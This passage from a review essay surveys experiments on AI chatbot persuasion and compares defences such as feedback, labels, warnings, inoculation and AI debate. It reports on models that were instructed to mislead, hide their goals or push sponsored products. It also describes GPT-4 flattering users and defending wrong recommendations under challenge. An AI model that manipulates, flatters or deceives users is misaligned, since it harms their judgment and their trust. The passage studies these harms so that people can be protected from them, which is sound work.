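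Hackenburg and colleagues found a likely reason when they looked at who had responded. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who already did. Political scientists call the change in opinion persuasion and the increase in signing mobilisation. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, but it fits the other results, since a supporter of nuclear disarmament doesn't need more facts about warheads to sign. So an AI can change what people do without changing what they think, and comparing opinion ratings from before and after wouldn't detect it.

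### Relying on your own sense of being influenced

Noticing a chatbot's manipulation can protect people only if bad influence feels different from good influence. Many people would probably expect to notice it. This defence would take little effort, because they could listen to anything and discount whatever felt wrong.

People seem to have some sense of how much an AI affects their opinions. In the first petition experiment, the versions of the AI that people felt they learned most from also tended to change their opinions most, with a correlation of 0.87. But people also feel informed by false claims, and they underrate the influence of a biased source. Someone who discounts only what feels manipulative will therefore reject a clumsy appeal but accept a fluent list of facts that includes invented ones.

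How much people felt they had learned had no such relationship with signing (r = −0.15). A supporter who signs after a chatbot encourages them may correctly report that their opinion hasn't changed, and so see no reason to be careful. Checking whether their opinion has changed therefore can't protect people from being talked into acting on a view they already hold.

People can judge how far AI has moved them more reliably from a written record than from a feeling. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Someone who writes down a rating of 50 for a housing policy before asking AI about it, and 62 afterwards, knows that they have moved 12 points. They still have to decide whether the argument justified the change, but if they decide it didn't, they know which rating to go back to.

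## Which defences work and what they cost

A written record of your ratings can show you how far a chatbot has changed your views, but only afterwards. Other defences are meant to work earlier, by helping people decide which arguments to accept. They may leave people as easy to mislead as before, or they may also stop people from accepting correct arguments. Judging a defence therefore requires measuring how much it weakens persuasion by false arguments and how much it weakens persuasion by true ones, but few researchers have measured both.

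### Finding out how often the AI was right

People often learn whom to trust by seeing who turns out to be right. In four experiments on repeated advice, Jones and colleagues tested whether this works with AI. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. They rated their confidence in each answer, discussed five of the questions with an adviser, and answered those five again.

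The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always opposed the participant's answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did. The table shows the share who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

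| Experiment and adviser | People | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Adviser half right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: GPT-5 | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another participant | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

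Changing people's answers to the fifth question was much harder in the third experiment than in the first two. In the first two, people were little more than 20% confident in their answer, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. In the third, the fifth question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

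In the third experiment, when people were told whether the model's answers were right, the always-right model persuaded 67% of them and the always-wrong model 21%. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the model less persuasive. The always-wrong model persuaded 48% and the always-right one 38%, a difference that could easily be chance.

So feedback protects people from a model that is consistently wrong and leaves a reliable model's influence intact. But people learn from it how reliable the adviser is, not whether a particular argument is sound. The 67% who gave in had seen GPT-4.5 be right four times before it talked them out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Only 38% gave in among people who had the same good advice but no feedback, so feedback had made people easier to mislead. A chatbot that is accurate about everything except its maker's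 products could mislead people about those products in the same way.

A bad record also made people discount good advice. In the first experiment, it reduced the model's effect on people's confidence more when the model then argued for a true answer than when it argued for a false one, although that comparison covers only 76 people. In the third experiment, a good record also made one-line hints with no reasons more effective (25% against 6% with feedback), which suggests that people were learning how reliable the source was, not warming to it as they talked.

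Outside a laboratory, people seldom get feedback this quick or clear. Someone who takes career advice may wait years to find out whether it was good, and even then can't tell how much it affected the result. People can sometimes recognise a false answer on their own. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, the model persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet people who had just resisted several wrong answers were no more wary of the model on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people trusted their own view enough to keep it, but not enough to conclude that the model was unreliable.

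Many people followed the model's advice even though they considered it unreliable. In the first experiment, people who had received only wrong advice rated the model's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them still took its final answer. They were also unsure whether the model was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them, two problems that call for different precautions.

### Human advisers, confidence and flattery

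In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 got people to agree with it 83% of the time across all five questions, compared with 65% for human advisers. It led from the first conversation, before any adviser had a track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it only when they learn of errors.

A good record helped GPT-5 but made no clear difference for human advisers, possibly because ordinary people can't explain physics well even when they have the right answer. When arguing for a true answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations (one claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall), compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

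The truth advantage that these experiments found among confident people came mostly from those who were right to begin with. The models persuaded an estimated 82% of people who were right and 50% confident, but only 60% of those who were right and 90% confident. Among people who were wrong, the estimate fell only from 83% to 77%. Confidence was therefore a good defence in that it protected right answers much more than wrong ones. But people can't become confident at will, and 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

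The advantage of arguing for true answers was also clearer for human persuaders. In the last conversation, they succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Its gap may be smaller because better persuaders rely less on the truth.

People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were somewhat harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as knowing more physics, logic or probability were not. The researchers pooled true and false claims for this analysis, so the first group may have resisted some true claims too.

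Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to success, including when it came in the model's first message. Misleading statements also predicted success. Appeals to authority and acknowledging the other person's point were linked to failure, but neither link remained when the researchers analysed all the tactics together. The tactics were not randomly assigned, so the link with flattery may arise because a model flatters people who already seem to be changing their minds.

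Most of these participants were American undergraduates, none earned money for being right, and all five conversations took place in one sitting. People might watch an adviser's record more carefully if a mistake had consequences for them.

### Labels and warnings

Feedback requires a known answer, and most political arguments don't have one. A government can require a label on any conversation, and since 2 August 2026 Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI.

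There is little sign that labelling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message from GPT-4o about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and others nothing about its author. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed that increase by 0.1 points compared with no label (margin of error about 2 points). Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it.

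Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people found identical arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI than when they were labelled as human. But a label adds little in a chat window, because people already know they are talking to an AI. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr added a prominent AI label to their political chatbot, people's views moved 13.1 points, about as far as those of people who saw no label.

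Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group new information on a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal. These participants moved only 6.3 points. They argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, though they wrote slightly more messages than the others and didn't get angrier.

A warning can help even when people don't see the model's instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand told some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this kind of warning cut persuasion by 48%. Also telling participants which side the model would take made no detectable difference, and general trust in AI didn't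 fall significantly.

That 48% may be too high. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each topic and pooled the percentages. When they pooled the reductions in points instead, the warnings reduced movement by 2.1 points. The average movement without a warning was 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction closer to 25%. The two results probably differ because people moved much further on some topics than on others.

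Another experiment found no clear benefit from warnings. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 readers chose a free e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were marked as sponsored behind the scenes. People using an ordinary search page picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, compared with 61.2% for people using a chatbot instructed to push those books. With a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning, the chatbot rate was 55.5%. That difference could be chance, but the experiment could also have missed a drop of about 12 points. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent lowered the rate more, to 40.7%, so a company that wants to escape notice has to give up some influence.

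The autocomplete experiments in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026) also tested warnings. The researchers cautioned some participants about the AI before they wrote and others afterwards. Both groups still moved toward the AI's position, and Mor Naaman told *Scientific American* that "nothing helped".

Warnings may work best when people have an argument to dispute. People who know that a chatbot is campaigning can look for flaws in its argument, but they have no argument to examine when choosing between two appealing novels or accepting a suggested end to a sentence. The writing experiment also warned people about misinformation, which prepares them poorly for suggestions that are one-sided but not false. No experiment has compared these explanations directly.

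### When a warning protects a mistake

DiGiuseppe and Robison's (2026) ChatGPT experiment on economics, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, can show whether a warning makes people less receptive to true arguments. The political experiments can't show this because they don't classify either side as true. DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before ChatGPT argued for the economists' view, some participants read a warning that its training data favoured the political party they opposed. A stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

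The stronger message reduced persuasion by 28%. People who saw it wrote more and argued harder with ChatGPT, just as people did when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed that a chatbot was campaigning. But arguing back can protect a mistaken view as well as a sound one. Without any message, 34.4% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who saw it, so about one person in eight kept a misconception that they would otherwise have dropped.

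This message attacked the AI's political loyalties. A neutral warning may do less harm, since announcing the AI's aim in *Just the Facts* didn't detectably weaken debunking.

To see why a defence's drawbacks matter, suppose 1,000 people in a town believe a false rumour that the tap water is poisoned, and another 1,000 don't. The believers all talk to a chatbot that corrects the rumour, and the others all talk to one that spreads it. Each chatbot persuades 400 people.

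| Defence | Stop believing | Start believing | Believers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Blanket: halves all persuasion | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Selective: halves false persuasion only | 400 | 200 | 800 |

The blanket discount halves successful debunking along with successful deception, and the town ends up with as many mistaken people as before. The discount would do harm if the honest chatbot had the larger audience. If only 250 people talked to the chatbot spreading the rumour, the town would finally have 850 believers with the discount and 700 without a defence. A blanket discount helps only where deception persuades more people than correction does.

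A real warning may fall somewhere between the two. If it cut false persuasion by 48% and true persuasion by 28%, the town in the table would have 920 believers. But those percentages come from different warnings, topics and participants, and Orchinik and Rand say that their warning's effect on beneficial persuasion still needs testing. Until someone tests the same warning on both true and false arguments, we won't know whether it makes people more discerning or only harder to persuade.

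### Knowing about AI, and challenging it

In theory, understanding how AI works should protect people more selectively than a warning, because it could help them recognise when a model is slanting its answers. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans discussed obscure subjects such as the Lacey Act of 1900 with GPT-3.5, then divided a city's budget with its help. Hidden instructions gave the model a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. People's opinions and budgets mostly moved with the slant, even when it went against their own party's usual views. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points.

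Participants who reported knowing more about AI changed their views slightly less. This is weak evidence for teaching people about AI, since this knowledge wasn't randomly assigned and people who have it may differ in other ways. Petrova reports in *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* (2025) that about half of those who used a biased model identified it as biased afterwards, but their views had changed just as much as everyone else's.

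This is understandable, because people can know that a source leans left without knowing what a neutral one would have written about the Lacey Act. Those who have never heard of the law have nothing else to go on. Some participants may also have noticed the slant only when the researchers asked about it.

A sceptical user might question the model instead. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants, who were using GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. According to Walsh in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, when the consultants challenged GPT-4's recommendation, it defended the recommendation harder, even when it was wrong. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". GPT-4 began by adding statistics. If the consultants persisted, it apologised, flattered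 them and promised to be transparent without changing its conclusion, then used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, its logic and their working relationship.

Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants gave in, so the study is better evidence of what GPT-4 wrote than of whether it persuaded them. Unlike GPT-4 in this study, other models adopt a user's mistake under pressure, as happened in the tests of climate questions, so a model's firmness is a poor guide to whether it is right.

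A model's outright concession can be more informative. Across experiments 1 to 4 by Jones and colleagues, models abandoned a false answer in 8.0% of the conversations where they had to defend one, but abandoned a true answer in only 1 of 1,467 conversations. They also conceded more often to people who disagreed with them, so challenging a model sometimes exposed a false answer without undermining a true one. However, nearly half of the concessions concerned a single puzzle about sourdough, and GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. As models follow their instructions more reliably, users may lose this signal.

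### Inoculation, delay and a second AI

In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that weakened arguments could prepare people to resist stronger ones, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. Researchers now use this "inoculation" against online misinformation by showing people mild examples of manipulative techniques. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a trial that showed 90-second videos of this kind to about 5.4 million YouTube users, and proposes letting people experience AI failures in the same way.

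Inoculation has some of the best evidence of being selective. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of 33 experiments, with 37,075 participants, in which inoculation helped people tell reliable content from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. In another five studies, people who learned to recognise emotional manipulation got better at spotting it, but they got better at telling true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Nearly all this evidence comes from posts and videos that are the same for every viewer. A chatbot can mix honest help with manipulation and switch approaches when one fails, and it is not known whether inoculation works against that.

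Delaying a decision has been tested even less as a defence. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines a chatbot meant to help people reflect on a decision. It kept asking them to decide, often while praising one of the options, and one request in seven came after the person had declined to choose. People made the weakest commitments in the trial after those repeated requests, though people who hesitate may be less committed anyway. The proposed remedy is for the chatbot to ask once and accept "I'm not sure" as an answer, which would be a very small change.

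Some interfaces also impose longer pauses. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists one that withholds the AI's suggestion for 30 seconds and another that makes people decide on their own first. Neither is likely to be enough by itself. Everyone in the repeated-advice experiments answered alone before getting advice, yet without feedback the always-wrong model still persuaded nearly half of them to abandon an answer they were almost sure of. A delay after the conversation might help more, because it gives people time to look something up.

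There is better evidence for hearing from a second AI. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judged claims about Covid-19. Among those who followed a debate between two opposed models, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Among those who consulted a single model assigned to one side, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%, and they often became more confident whether or not they were right. The debates must have moved people toward the truth more often than away from it, which a defence that made people resist every argument equally couldn't have done.

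People who had heard both sides were still wrong about 30% of the time on claims with known answers. Debate also takes longer than asking one question, and users have to want it. Asking one model for both sides is easier, but it has the weaknesses of a shared source. Walsh describes a version for companies in which a separate "judge agent" criticises the first model's output, so that an employee doesn't have to argue with it alone.

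### Defences for listeners and rules for developers

Most of these defences require something of the listener, but a developer can instead change what the model does. The accuracy instruction in the chemtrails study is the clearest example of a selective defence in these experiments, because it weakened the case for conspiracy theories far more than the case against them. The corrective conversations in that study also worked, but only because the researchers knew whom they had misled. Hackenburg and colleagues found that limiting the AI's length and speed was enough to remove its lead over coached debaters, but those limits would also restrict honest explanations.

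The accuracy instruction relied on GPT-4o's ability to identify false claims, which listeners mostly lack. To protect themselves, all users would have to check claims in the middle of a conversation, and even professional fact-checkers find checking claims hard. It would be hardest for people who know little about a subject, who have the most reason to ask about it.

People would then have to trust developers to include an accuracy instruction, and companies have reasons to leave it out. Models are expensive to run, and Salvi and colleagues point out that advertising is an attractive way to pay for them. They add that outsiders can hardly audit a chatbot without access to its objectives and logs. Katharina Reinecke, who worked on the study of biased chatbots, told Petrova that the ease of slanting a model "gives any creator so much power".

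The objection is right that the question of trust remains, but it becomes easier to answer. One regulator or research group, if given access, can investigate a chatbot on behalf of millions of listeners who couldn't each do so themselves. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of a chatbot's purpose to be binding and open to audit, because a disclosure written by a dishonest campaign would mislead people. They point to the EU's rules on political advertising, which already require advertisers to name their sponsors. None of this would stop someone from running a freely available model on their own computer, so listeners would still need their own defences.

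Outside auditors could also publish how often each model is wrong, feedback that chatbot users seldom get. Earlier experiments that Jones and colleagues cite found that people rely more on systems described to them as accurate. But a single overall score could do harm, because a good record makes a later falsehood more persuasive. Auditors would need to report errors by subject and examine most closely the subjects in which the developer has a stake.
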